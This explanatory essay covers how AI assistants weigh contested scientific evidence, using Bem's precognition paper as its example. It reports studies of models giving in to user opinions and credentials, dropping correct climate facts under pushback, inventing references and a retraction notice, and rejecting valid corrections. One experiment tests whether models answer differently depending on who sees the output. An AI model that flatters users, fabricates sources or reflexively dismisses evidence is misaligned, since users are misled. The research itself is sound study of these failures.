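# How an AI assistant should weigh credentialed but contested evidence that a user presents

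## The problem and the concepts needed to judge it

People sometimes give an AI assistant evidence, such as a journal article, a professor's statement, or a review that pools many studies. This usually helps, because the assistant may lack the information or have an outdated version of it. The harder case is evidence that looks like good science but whose conclusion most specialists in the field doubt. The assistant then has to decide how much to change its answer, and the user, who often has no training in the field, relies on it to get this right.

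Suppose a user pastes in a paper by Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, and asks whether the assistant now accepts precognition, the supposed ability to perceive future events that nobody could have inferred. The paper, *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), is genuine and passed peer review (scrutiny by other researchers before publication) at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. It describes nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, eight of which gave statistically significant results. Bem wrote in it that most academic psychologists think such phenomena are unlikely to exist. An assistant would be wrong to reply "yes, this settles it", or to reply "no, that is pseudoscience" without reading past the title. Describing each mistake precisely requires some terms.

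### Credentialed but contested evidence

Bem's paper is an example of credentialed but contested evidence. This kind of evidence has marks of scientific standing, such as peer review, qualified authors or a known journal, but many specialists reject or doubt its conclusion.

A contested paper is part of the evidence on a question, while misinformation misreports what the evidence as a whole supports. The committee behind the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation about science as information whose claims are "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The sentence "science has shown that people can sense the future" fits that definition. The sentence "a Cornell psychologist published nine experiments, and eight gave significant results" does not, because it is true and leaves open where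 the balance of evidence lies. The committee would add that a true sentence can still imply a false one. It cites an accurate 2022 newspaper headline that vaccinated people now made up most COVID deaths, which anti-vaccine groups shared as if it showed that the vaccines had failed.

A bare opinion is very weak evidence. If the user had written only "I'm sure precognition is real", the assistant would have learned almost nothing about precognition. A professor's unsupported statement falls somewhere between a bare opinion and data. It carries some weight if the professor works on the question, since it may reflect data that the user has not seen, and much less if the professor works in another subject.

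Settled science also has credentials, but specialists broadly agree on it after long testing. The National Academies committee gives the circulation of the blood and the atomic structure of matter as examples. Settled claims can still be overturned, though more slowly than claims in a young field. Some disputes among experts are hardly about evidence. Specialists have argued for years over whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or at 50, with each side accusing the other of misinformation or unethical advice. The committee reads the data as supporting either age, depending on whether one cares more about missed cancers or about overdiagnosis. An assistant would therefore misunderstand this dispute if it treated it as a question of which side had the better studies.

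### What the numbers in a paper mean

In Bem's first experiment, 100 students repeatedly guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the position only after each guess. With erotic pictures, the students were right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, and Bem reported p = .01 and d = 0.25.

The first of these figures is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect and the rest of the statistical model holds. If nobody can sense the future, about one experiment in a hundred like this one would still produce a hit rate at least this high. Many readers wrongly conclude from this that precognition is 99 per cent certain. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) reject this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance. A p-value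 describes how compatible the data are with a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. They add that a p-value near .05, taken alone, is only weak evidence against the assumption of no effect.

The *effect size* is how large the effect is. Each student saw twelve or eighteen erotic pictures, so an extra 3.1 percentage points comes to roughly half an additional correct guess per student. The index d measures the effect in standard deviations of individual scores, so a d of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation. A large enough sample will give even a tiny effect a very small p-value, so a small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large.

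A p-value also loses its meaning if the researcher ran many analyses and reported the best one. If a researcher tests twenty independent outcomes and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one comes out below .05 is about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single outcome named in advance. The usual remedy is *preregistration*, which means publicly fixing a study's hypothesis and analysis before anyone sees the data. Under the scheme in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers must also report every analysis they planned, which stops them from quietly dropping the failures. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, point out that preregistration cannot by itself correct a flawed analysis.

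Selection also happens after a study ends. *Publication bias* is the distortion that arises when journals publish positive results more often than negative ones. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 152 ordinary articles with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal decides whether to publish before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the newer format for hypotheses they already doubt, but the paper gives bias as another plausible cause.

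A *replication* is a new study that repeats an earlier one with fresh data to see whether the result recurs. A finding's *replication status* is what such attempts have shown so far, or the fact that nobody has made one. *Feeling the future*, the entry for Bem's paper in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one gave a mixed result. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) object to the common definition and argue that a study is a replication only if any possible outcome would be evidence about the original claim. The common definition is good enough for most purposes, but theirs is useful for judging whether someone is arguing in good faith. Someone who cites successful repetitions but explains away each failure as a change in conditions is not treating those studies as replications in this sense.

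Finally, a user may bring a *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of the results of many studies. Four equally large studies with effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45 combine to an average of 0.25, with half the standard error of any one of them. This added precision is why meta-analyses carry such authority. But suppose six more studies of the same size, averaging zero, were never published. The true average is then 0.10, so the published figure is precise but too high. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues warn that meta-analysis can "mislead seriously" for reasons like this in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews.

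### Bayes' rule in odds form

To decide how much to believe a claim, a reader also needs a *prior*, the probability given to the claim before counting the new evidence, and a way to combine the prior with these figures.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance, to take the illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). A prior of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. The strength of the evidence is the *Bayes factor*: how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example that Schubert and colleagues use, a Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times more likely under the one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule then reads:

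**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor**

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and a paper reports results that are ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (a Bayes factor of 10). The paper raises the odds from 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9 per cent, so the claim is still probably false. If the prior had been 50 per cent, the same paper would have raised the probability to 91 per cent. Two careful readers can therefore agree about how strong a study is and disagree about whether to believe the claim. A second, independent study of equal strength would raise the doubted claim from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. If there were instead a failed replication with a Bayes factor of one tenth, the probability would return to 1 per cent.

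A prior of exactly zero behaves differently, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Bem cites a 1979 survey of 1,100 American college professors in which 34 per cent of the psychologists and 2 per cent of the other respondents called psi (telepathy, precognition and the like) impossible. If they meant this literally, no experiment could have changed their minds. Presumably most of them meant "extremely improbable", which is a defensible prior that evidence can still change.

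The rule also requires counting each piece of evidence only once. Bem's paper has been public since 2011, and a language model's training data very likely included both the paper and the replies to it. If the model's starting probability already reflects them, the right change when a user pastes in the paper may be close to zero. A paper published last week is probably not in the training data, so it could justify a larger change.

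Real conversations seldom provide exact values for any of this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted, without assuming that language models compute it. Using the rule this way is enough to describe the two errors.

### Capitulation and reflexive dismissal

*Capitulation* is moving towards a claim further than the evidence presented warrants. In the example above, the evidence warranted a move from 1 per cent to 9. An assistant that tells the user the question is now "about fifty-fifty" has treated the Bayes factor as 99 when it was 10. It has overstated the strength of the evidence about tenfold, even though it has not endorsed the claim.

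Partial overshooting of this sort is easy to miss. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will collapse and who tells a hopeful boss that things "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has shaded the answer in the boss's direction without agreeing with the boss. *Pander Score* measures such shading in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps represent equally strong evidence, because raw percentages hide it. Going from 50 per cent to 55 takes a Bayes factor of about 1.2, while going from 95 to 99 takes one of about 5.

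Their example shows *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports. Capitulation overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same thing. A user may paste in Bem's paper with no opinion of it, or hoping to see it refuted, and the assistant may still defer to the professor and the journal. Changing an answer is also not always a fault. Botas and colleagues note that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. Users need *in-context updating*, in which a model revises its answer in response to information supplied in the conversation. It is difficult to separate the warranted part of a revision from the excess, and the framework in *BASIL* (2025) is meant to do this.

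*Reflexive dismissal* is rejecting a claim without giving the evidence presented any weight. The assistant acts as though the Bayes factor were 1 without checking whether it is. A low final probability doesn't show that an assistant has made this error, since the careful assistant in the example also concludes "probably false". An assistant that reads the paper, finds a fatal flaw and keeps its original probability hasn't made it either. Under-reaction is a milder error in which the assistant updates too little, for example moving to 3 per cent when it should have moved to 9.

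Both errors harm the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner, given data selected to fit its current hypothesis, grows steadily more confident without getting closer to the truth. If the assistant merely defers to a contested paper, the user also counts that paper twice, once on reading it and again when the assistant's agreement looks like a second opinion.

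A user who hears only "that's pseudoscience" cannot tell whether the rejection is informed or prejudiced, and learns nothing about replication or publication bias that would help with the next paper. The dismissed claim is also sometimes true. The National Academies committee concedes that the bodies establishing scientific consensus can be biased and can discount views that challenge it. Bem is right, whatever one thinks of his experiments, that the lack of any theory to explain precognition justifies asking for extraordinary evidence but not rejecting all the evidence in advance.

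An assistant cannot solve the problem by guarding only against capitulation or only against dismissal. Shapira and colleagues found that models which yield less to users also tend to yield less to reliable sources, so reducing capitulation can increase dismissal.

### The standard for judging an update

The quality of an update depends on the support available when the assistant made it, not on whether the claim later proves true. Shapira and colleagues adopt this standard for language models because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion sometimes happens to be right. Grading an update by its outcome holds the model responsible for information it could not have used. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the prevailing view was that the virus spread through surfaces, and evidence for airborne spread accumulated later. An assistant that gave the surface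 view substantial weight at the time, and said how new the evidence was, answered well.

Outcomes across many claims can still show that an assistant is judging evidence badly. The test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims held with that confidence prove true. If an assistant gives a probability of 9 per cent to each of a hundred doubted claims and nine of them turn out true, it is well calibrated, and it made no mistake about those nine. If forty turn out true, something is wrong with how it sets its priors or reads its evidence, even though no single case could have shown it.

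The word "available" needs a broad reading. It covers the pasted text and whatever the model retained from training. For an assistant with a search tool, it should also cover what a brief search would have found. If such an assistant tells the user that Bem's result stands unchallenged, the seven failed replications count against its answer, even if nobody mentioned them in the conversation.

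## How current assistants err in both directions

In most experiments on capitulation, researchers take a question with a known answer, give the model some reason to abandon that answer, and count how often it does. The questions come from exams, textbooks and established climate science, which makes scoring easy, but the results bear only indirectly on a contested paper like Bem's. A model that gives up a textbook fact because a user objected has plainly made a mistake, but a contested claim has no agreed answer, so some change of position may be right. Still, the experiments measure how strongly models react to opinions, credentials and repetition, and an assistant will presumably react similarly when a user presents a contested paper.

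### The pull of a credential

Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They asked each model hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one added sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they had another model score all the choices and picked the wrong one with the highest score. The added sentence came either with the question or after the model had answered, as a challenge beginning "Are you sure?"

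Depending on the version, the sentence attributed answer C to the user, a friend, a professor who teaches the subject, a peer-reviewed reference, or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned C. None included any data or argument. A user who pastes in a published paper supplies both a credential and some content, but this experiment measures only the effect of the credential.

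The models often switched to a wrong answer when the user believed it, but did so far more often when an apparently credible outside source supported it. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer tended to side with the professor. The models also gave the user's opinion more weight than a friend's, which is hard to justify, since neither came with any support.

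The lookup tool was especially influential, but most models moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer. This is worrying if an assistant is supposed to check sources, because an assistant with this habit gives a user's unverified description of a paper almost as much weight as the paper itself.

In a separate run, the sentence gave the source's track record as right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Models followed the source more often as the figure rose, as they should. To calculate how far they should have moved, suppose a question has ten options and the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time names a given option with probability 0.9 if that option is correct and about 0.011 if it is not. Its answer therefore has a Bayes factor of 81. The factor is 9 for the 50 per cent source. Even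 the 20 per cent source has a factor of 2.25, because it does better than guessing.

Suppose a model puts 99 per cent on its own answer and 0.5 per cent on the option that the 90 per cent source names. The factor of 81 raises the odds for the source's option over the model's answer from 1:198 to about 1:2.4, so the model should keep its answer. A model that put only 70 per cent on its own answer and 20 per cent on the other option should switch. Moving from a right answer to a wrong one is therefore sometimes good reasoning from misleading evidence, and nobody can identify those cases from the adoption rate without also knowing how sure the model was beforehand. The failures are clearest when the user offered only an opinion.

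### Whether the model is trying to please

Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false belief shifted a model's answers by a similar amount whether or not the model was told that the user would see them. In half the runs, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and in the other half that only an independent grader would see it. Both times they said that the score depended on factual correctness alone. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that companies train models on human ratings, and that people rate agreement highly. But if a model agrees merely to please the user, it should answer differently when the user cannot see the answer.

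A result like this would also appear if the models had ignored the instructions. The researchers therefore asked the models who would receive the output, and added a second task with points at stake. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. A model that understood this should choose RELAY when the user would receive the response and SAFE when only the grader would. The models did use the information when points depended on it, so inattention is a poor explanation for the earlier result. The experiment counts against the idea that the models adjust their answers to whoever is reading, though training for approval may still have created the habit of agreeing.

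Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is in-context updating gone wrong, in which the model treats the user's assertion as evidence and gives it too much weight. One set of results in their appendix fits this account badly. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions after the user had said things like "I really want the answer to be C". A wish is not evidence about an exam question, so its Bayes factor is 1. Llama still yielded on 57.7 per cent of the questions, about the same as when users stated a belief or a doubt (57.4 per cent). Qwen yielded on 73.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for beliefs and doubts, which is hard to explain as weighing evidence.

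A sharper test would have a professor state a hope instead of a judgment, so that the user has the credential but offers no knowledge. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes one prompt in which a professor in the field insists that the answer is C and another in which the professor says it would make their day if the answer were C. A model that responds to what professors know should follow only the first. In a third prompt, the user admits to being nearly always wrong about such things and then guesses C, which should, if anything, make C less likely.

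### Less sycophancy, less warranted updating

A model can avoid capitulating by never changing its answer. To test whether the less sycophantic models were also less likely to accept corrections, Shapira and colleagues added questions that each model had first answered incorrectly and had the user or the outside source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half of the new set. The table gives the share of suggestions that the two Claude models adopted.

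| Model | Suggestion from the user | Same suggestion from a source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus gave a textbook or an expert barely more weight than it gave a user's hunch, so it rejected many corrections that Sonnet accepted, though it would look much better than Sonnet on a test of sycophancy alone. Sonnet made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly four in five bare opinions. These figures mix right suggestions with wrong ones, so they are not error rates. A good judge of evidence would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and neither model comes close.

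Opus may have been surer of its answers, which would make it less likely to change them no matter who was speaking. Shapira and colleagues raise this possibility, so they also compared each model with itself under different instructions. They added system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see) that warned against deferring to the user and mentioned nobody else. The models then followed the user less, but they also followed reliable sources less, and the two drops were strongly correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). An operator who tells an assistant not to give in to users may therefore also make it less willing to accept reliable sources such as textbooks.

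The prompts also helped least when users gave reasons, as a user who presents a paper does. When users only stated a belief or doubt, a prompt telling Llama to reflect cut its rate of yielding from 57.4 to 21.8 per cent. When users attached a reason to the wrong answer, the same prompt only cut the rate from 89.7 to 79.2 per cent, and a more assertive prompt made almost no difference. These reasons were empty, such as "the wording rules out the other choices", and a published study is a far better reason. The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent.

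Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the two behaviours rely on some of the same parts of the model. A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called weights, learned during training. For each weight *w* in the two small models, the researchers estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become if they set *w* to zero. The estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, averaged over 512 examples, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic answer. They kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million. They chose these weights without using any examples that included an outside source.

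This edit reduced yielding from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent in Llama and from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent in Qwen, while scores on general tasks changed little. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. But the edited models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right.

The change reduced Llama's useful updating more than its harmful updating. Before it, a user's bare statement of a wrong answer shifted Llama's log-odds by 5.59 on average (in natural logarithms), equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 270. Afterwards the factor was about 38. For a reliable source naming the right answer, the factor fell from about 460 to about 17. The change worked better on Qwen, reducing the log-odds effect of users' wrong claims by about 42 per cent and that of reliable corrections by about 25 per cent.

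The overlap inside the models is only partial. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. Part of the mechanism for giving in to users therefore seems to be separate, and training might be able to reduce one behaviour without the other. Nobody can run this experiment on Claude or GPT without access to their weights, and small models may differ from large ones. In the behavioural tests, every model had to reply with a single letter, so none could answer that the professor was probably mistaken but had a point.

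### Pressure over several turns

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the models in the study explained established climate facts correctly 88 to 96 per cent of the time, and that climate scientists judged some of their longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence.

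Every model gave way on some answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, which would leave it between 55 and 59 per cent from a start of about 90. Of the answers that eventually changed, about eight in ten changed at the first sign of disagreement, according to Global Issues and Das. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, instead reports that eight out of ten models changed their responses. On the count used by Global Issues and Das, models gave up correct answers to roughly 25 to 28 questions in every hundred after an objection that contained no evidence.

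The climate study always applied pressure in the same order, so the later and stronger kinds, claimed expertise and invented evidence, were tried only on answers that had survived the first objection. The fact that only a fifth of the concessions came later therefore doesn't show that these kinds of pressure matter little. Shapira and colleagues varied the source while holding the claim fixed, and they found that credentials add a good deal of pressure. The user in the climate study was also wrong every time, so a model that never changed its answer would have got full marks, and the test could not have detected reflexive dismissal.

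In a part of the study closer to the problem of the pasted paper, researchers gave models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Global Issues reports that even the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and they were under no pressure to change their answers. An assistant that misjudges the direction of about a quarter of the evidence it reads will sometimes update the wrong way, however well it resists pressure. The task doesn't test whether a model can tell a strong study from a weak one. To test that, researchers would have to give models studies of differing quality and see whether the better ones changed their judgments more.

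Other experiments found very different rates. Batista and Griffiths cite Fanous and colleagues (2025), who found that models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7 per cent of medical and mathematical cases after users disagreed. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with an incorrect belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

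Differences in study design probably explain part of this spread. Researchers get a lower rate if they calculate it over all cases than if they include only those the model first answered correctly. Repeated challenges give a model more chances to concede than a single challenge does. Models choose a tempting wrong option more often than an implausible one, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately used tempting ones. The subject may matter too, because a model can redo a calculation but has to recall a fact about the climate. Because the studies differ in so many ways, a lower figure in one than in another is weak evidence that its models are less gullible.

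The same caution applies to rankings of companies. Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology and his colleagues pressed chatbots to accept falsehoods about films and novels. Claude resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind, according to the account that Stuff (2026) republished. But the two Claude models that Shapira and colleagues tested differed by 57 percentage points in how often they adopted a user's suggestion, so the brand is a poor guide to how a particular model will respond. KhudaBukhsh adds that nobody yet knows whether pressure works differently in discussions that involve uncertainty or expertise, as discussions of contested evidence do.

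*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not retreat towards false balance (presenting a settled matter as an even dispute) when questions about consensus science were phrased as a sceptical user would ask them. Sceptical phrasing is milder pressure than telling a model that the answer it has just given is wrong, which may explain much of the contrast with the climate study. The result is also less reassuring than it first appears. One model did not respond to the scepticism, and the researchers found no simple (linear) trace of the sceptical signal in its internal activity. A model that doesn't register a user's doubts will hold firm against good objections as well as bad ones.

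### Errors that a score for right answers misses

An assistant can also give in to a user without endorsing anything false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. One reply mentions "various theories", calls the scientific picture "complex and still debated", and asks what the user would like to know. It omits that scientists overwhelmingly reject the link and that the study behind the claim was retracted for fraud, so the user is left thinking the question is open. This fault is harder to spot when a claim is contested, because "still debated" may be true, as it is for Bem's work. The phrase misleads when the assistant uses it instead of estimating where the evidence points.

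Sometimes an assistant corrects a user, but the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases in models' replies to false assertions, in five languages including English and Yoruba. Models tended to respond ambiguously, surrounding their disagreement with affirmative wording. A study with 300 crowdworkers then linked the structure and phrasing of the pushback to how well it corrected people's beliefs. An answer can therefore be factually correct and still not change the user's mistaken belief.

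Assistants can also err in the other direction, by making stronger claims than the specialists they are supposed to represent. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) compares models' answers with statements from the 2023 synthesis report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Models frequently overestimated the impacts of climate change relative to the panel, and did so more when researchers asked them to answer as a climate scientist. If a user brings such a model a sound study whose moderate estimate agrees with the consensus, the model may mistake the study for a challenge to that consensus. An assistant can therefore dismiss evidence because it misjudges what most specialists think, as well as because it refuses to read the evidence.

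### What agreeable answers do to the user

The damage continues after the conversation if the user's beliefs have changed. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, even an ideal Bayesian user is misled, because they mistake the chatbot's selected examples for a fair sample.

In a simple example, users give hypothesis A a probability of 70 per cent and its rival B 30 per cent. Of these users, 70 per cent state A to the chatbot and the rest state B. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence drawn as if the stated hypothesis were true. Evidence of type *x* turns up 80 per cent of the time if A is true and 20 per cent if B is true. Overall, 62 per cent of users get *x* and become about 90 per cent confident in A, while the other 38 per cent fall to about 37 per cent. Average confidence in A is still exactly 70 per cent, so the users as a group have learned nothing.

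For a single user who keeps stating A, by contrast, the chatbot keeps drawing evidence from A, so about four out of five pieces will be of type *x*. Each of those four multiplies the user's odds by 4, and the fifth divides them by 4. The odds start at 7 to 3 and rise to about 149 to 1, or more than 99 per cent. They would rise just as quickly if B were true.

Batista and Griffiths tested this in a preregistered experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. A chatbot (GPT-5.1) gave them further sequences over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". When the chatbot supplied random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent of participants found it. Only 5.9 per cent found it with the chatbot's default behaviour, about the same as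 when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess (8.4 per cent). Participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the default chatbot, but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, as people saw their guesses fail.

More participants dropped out before the final rating in the random condition than in the others, which may distort that comparison somewhat. The task was also abstract and low-stakes, and people hold views on vaccines or diet more firmly than guesses about number sequences. But the default chatbot did harm even though its examples of the rule were valid. An assistant could do the same to someone who has just read Bem's paper and asks for similar research, by listing five more genuine experiments with positive results and leaving out the failed replications.

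## Checking the source and the present state of the claim

To judge a contested paper fairly, an assistant needs to know what the paper found and what has happened to the finding since. It should first restate the user's claim, confirm that the source exists, read what the study measured, and compare the study's conclusion with the user's. It should then look for corrections or a retraction, find replications and critiques along with the authors' replies, and note who disputes the claim and why. This order saves work because the assistant has less reason to continue if it can't find the paper or learns that the journal has retracted it. An assistant without a search tool can complete only some of these steps, and it should tell the user which ones it couldn't do.

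### The claim and the source

Suppose a user attaches a trial and writes, "So it's proven that vitamin C beats colds." The user could mean that vitamin C prevents colds, shortens them or eases the symptoms, and each claim needs different evidence. The assistant should choose a version that a study could contradict, such as "adults who take vitamin C every day catch fewer colds than adults who don't", and tell the user which one it chose. This requires no search. If the assistant skips this step, it may refute a stronger claim than the user made or endorse a stronger one than the trial supports.

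The paper may also not exist, since users sometimes get references from chatbots. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, reported in May 2026 on an analysis that found fabricated references in one in 277 of the year's papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Its *Weekend reads* (2025) had described a test in which researchers asked language models to review mental health research, and nearly two-thirds of the citations were fabricated or inaccurate. The problem may be shrinking, as a late November headline in *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". An assistant should therefore check a reference without presuming that it is fake.

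The assistant should look up the title, authors, journal and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and see whether they all lead to the same paper. It should also check that the journal is genuine, because some websites impersonate established journals. Retraction Watch lists more than 450 of these "hijacked" journals.

Without search, an assistant can't tell from memory whether a paper is real. It may never have seen a real paper, especially a recent one, and an invented title can sound familiar. It should therefore say what follows if the paper reports what the user has pasted. This also guards against trusting a user's report of a source too readily, a habit that Shapira and colleagues found.

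### What the study measured

The assistant should next read the methods and results to find out who took part, what the researchers compared, which outcome they measured and how large the difference was. It can then compare the paper's conclusion with the user's claim, which is often broader. A trial may have measured vitamin C in the blood while the user is talking about illness, or a study may have tested students while the user is talking about everyone. Even if Bem's curtain result is sound, it supports a much narrower claim than "people can see the future".

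An assistant that compares the user's claim with its own summary of the paper may miss such a gap. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to do so. It is safer to compare the user's claim with the sentence in the paper that states the main result. If the user has supplied only an abstract, the assistant should say so and ask for the methods and results.

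An assistant that thinks it has found a flaw in a paper should say exactly what the flaw is and how it could have produced the reported result. It should not hunt for any flaw that would justify rejecting the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 found clear errors in about 97 per cent or more of the articles from every journal, and GPT OSS found them in 58 to 95 per cent, depending on the journal. When Thelwall checked claims about 30 articles by hand, only two of the alleged errors were plausible and of any importance. If a model finds errors in nearly every paper, its verdicts can't help distinguish good papers from bad.

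### Corrections and retraction

A journal that finds a serious problem in a published paper can correct it, retract it (withdraw it from the scientific record), or attach a warning to it. In June 2026, according to Retraction Watch, *Science* flagged a paper which had found that AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories. An assistant should therefore look for any notice attached to a paper, not just the word "retracted".

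An AI assistant cannot rely on memory to tell whether an article has been retracted. Thelwall's main experiment used 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention online. The journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so these should have been easy cases. Working offline from each article's title and abstract, GPT OSS recognised 29 of the retractions (18 per cent), Gemma 3 recognised 25 (16 per cent) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12 per cent). The models classed all the other articles as not retracted, often on the grounds that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had only scanned the text for a notice.

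The models' explanations were usually wrong even when their answers were right. Gemma 3's explanation for the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity was data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility. But according to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, what the researchers measured and how they processed the data.

Thelwall also tested the three models on 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and false alarms were rare. Together, the models produced 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract. Nearly half of the full-text replies were missing or in an unusable format, so the reported error rate of 0.11 per cent excludes them.

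Pooled across the three models, the answer was "not retracted" for 85 per cent of the retracted papers and more than 99.9 per cent of the others, again from titles and abstracts. That answer therefore has a rough Bayes factor of 0.85 for retraction. If the probability that a paper has been retracted was 10 per cent before the model answered, it only falls to just under 9 per cent. Asking a second model adds little reassurance, because all three missed the same 125 retractions.

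The answer "retracted" is much more informative, raising the odds of a retraction by a factor of about 260, but retractions are rare. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. At those rates, a model's claim of retraction would be correct about 10 per cent of the time for an Elsevier paper and about 90 per cent for a Hindawi one. The real figures are probably lower, because the retractions in Thelwall's study were famous. A factor anywhere near this size is still a good reason to run a search, although Thelwall considers it safe to ignore such claims. But an assistant should not present the claim as fact without checking it. One model invented an entire retraction notice, including a charge of plagiarism, for a sound mathematics article.

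Larger models may recall more than these three, but no model can recall a retraction issued after its training ended, so the assistant has to check for one.

The main place to check for retractions is the Retraction Watch Database, which held over 68,000 in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch, but it is incomplete. When Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for most journals, agreed to acquire the database, the database listed 43,000 retractions and Crossref's own records listed 14,000. Combined, they covered only about 50,000 different retractions, so the database was missing roughly half of those in Crossref's records. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes a rival database with more than 130,000 records. Some of the difference may come from what each database counts as a withdrawal, but an assistant that finds nothing in one database should still check the journal's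 own page for the article.

A clean record is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. The eightyfold difference between Elsevier and Hindawi probably reflects how readily each publisher acts as well as how much bad work it printed. Publishers can also be slow to act. Retraction Watch reported in May 2026 that a BMJ Group journal had retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns, and that an Elsevier journal had removed two papers on caesium as a cancer treatment after 42 years. Honest work that later turns out to be wrong normally stays in the record without any notice.

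For a meta-analysis, the assistant should check the included studies as well as the article itself. A new flagging system found scores of retracted papers in Cochrane's medical reviews, which have a reputation for rigor. If the assistant can't search, it should say that it doesn't know whether the journal has corrected or retracted the paper, and tell the user where to enter the DOI to check.

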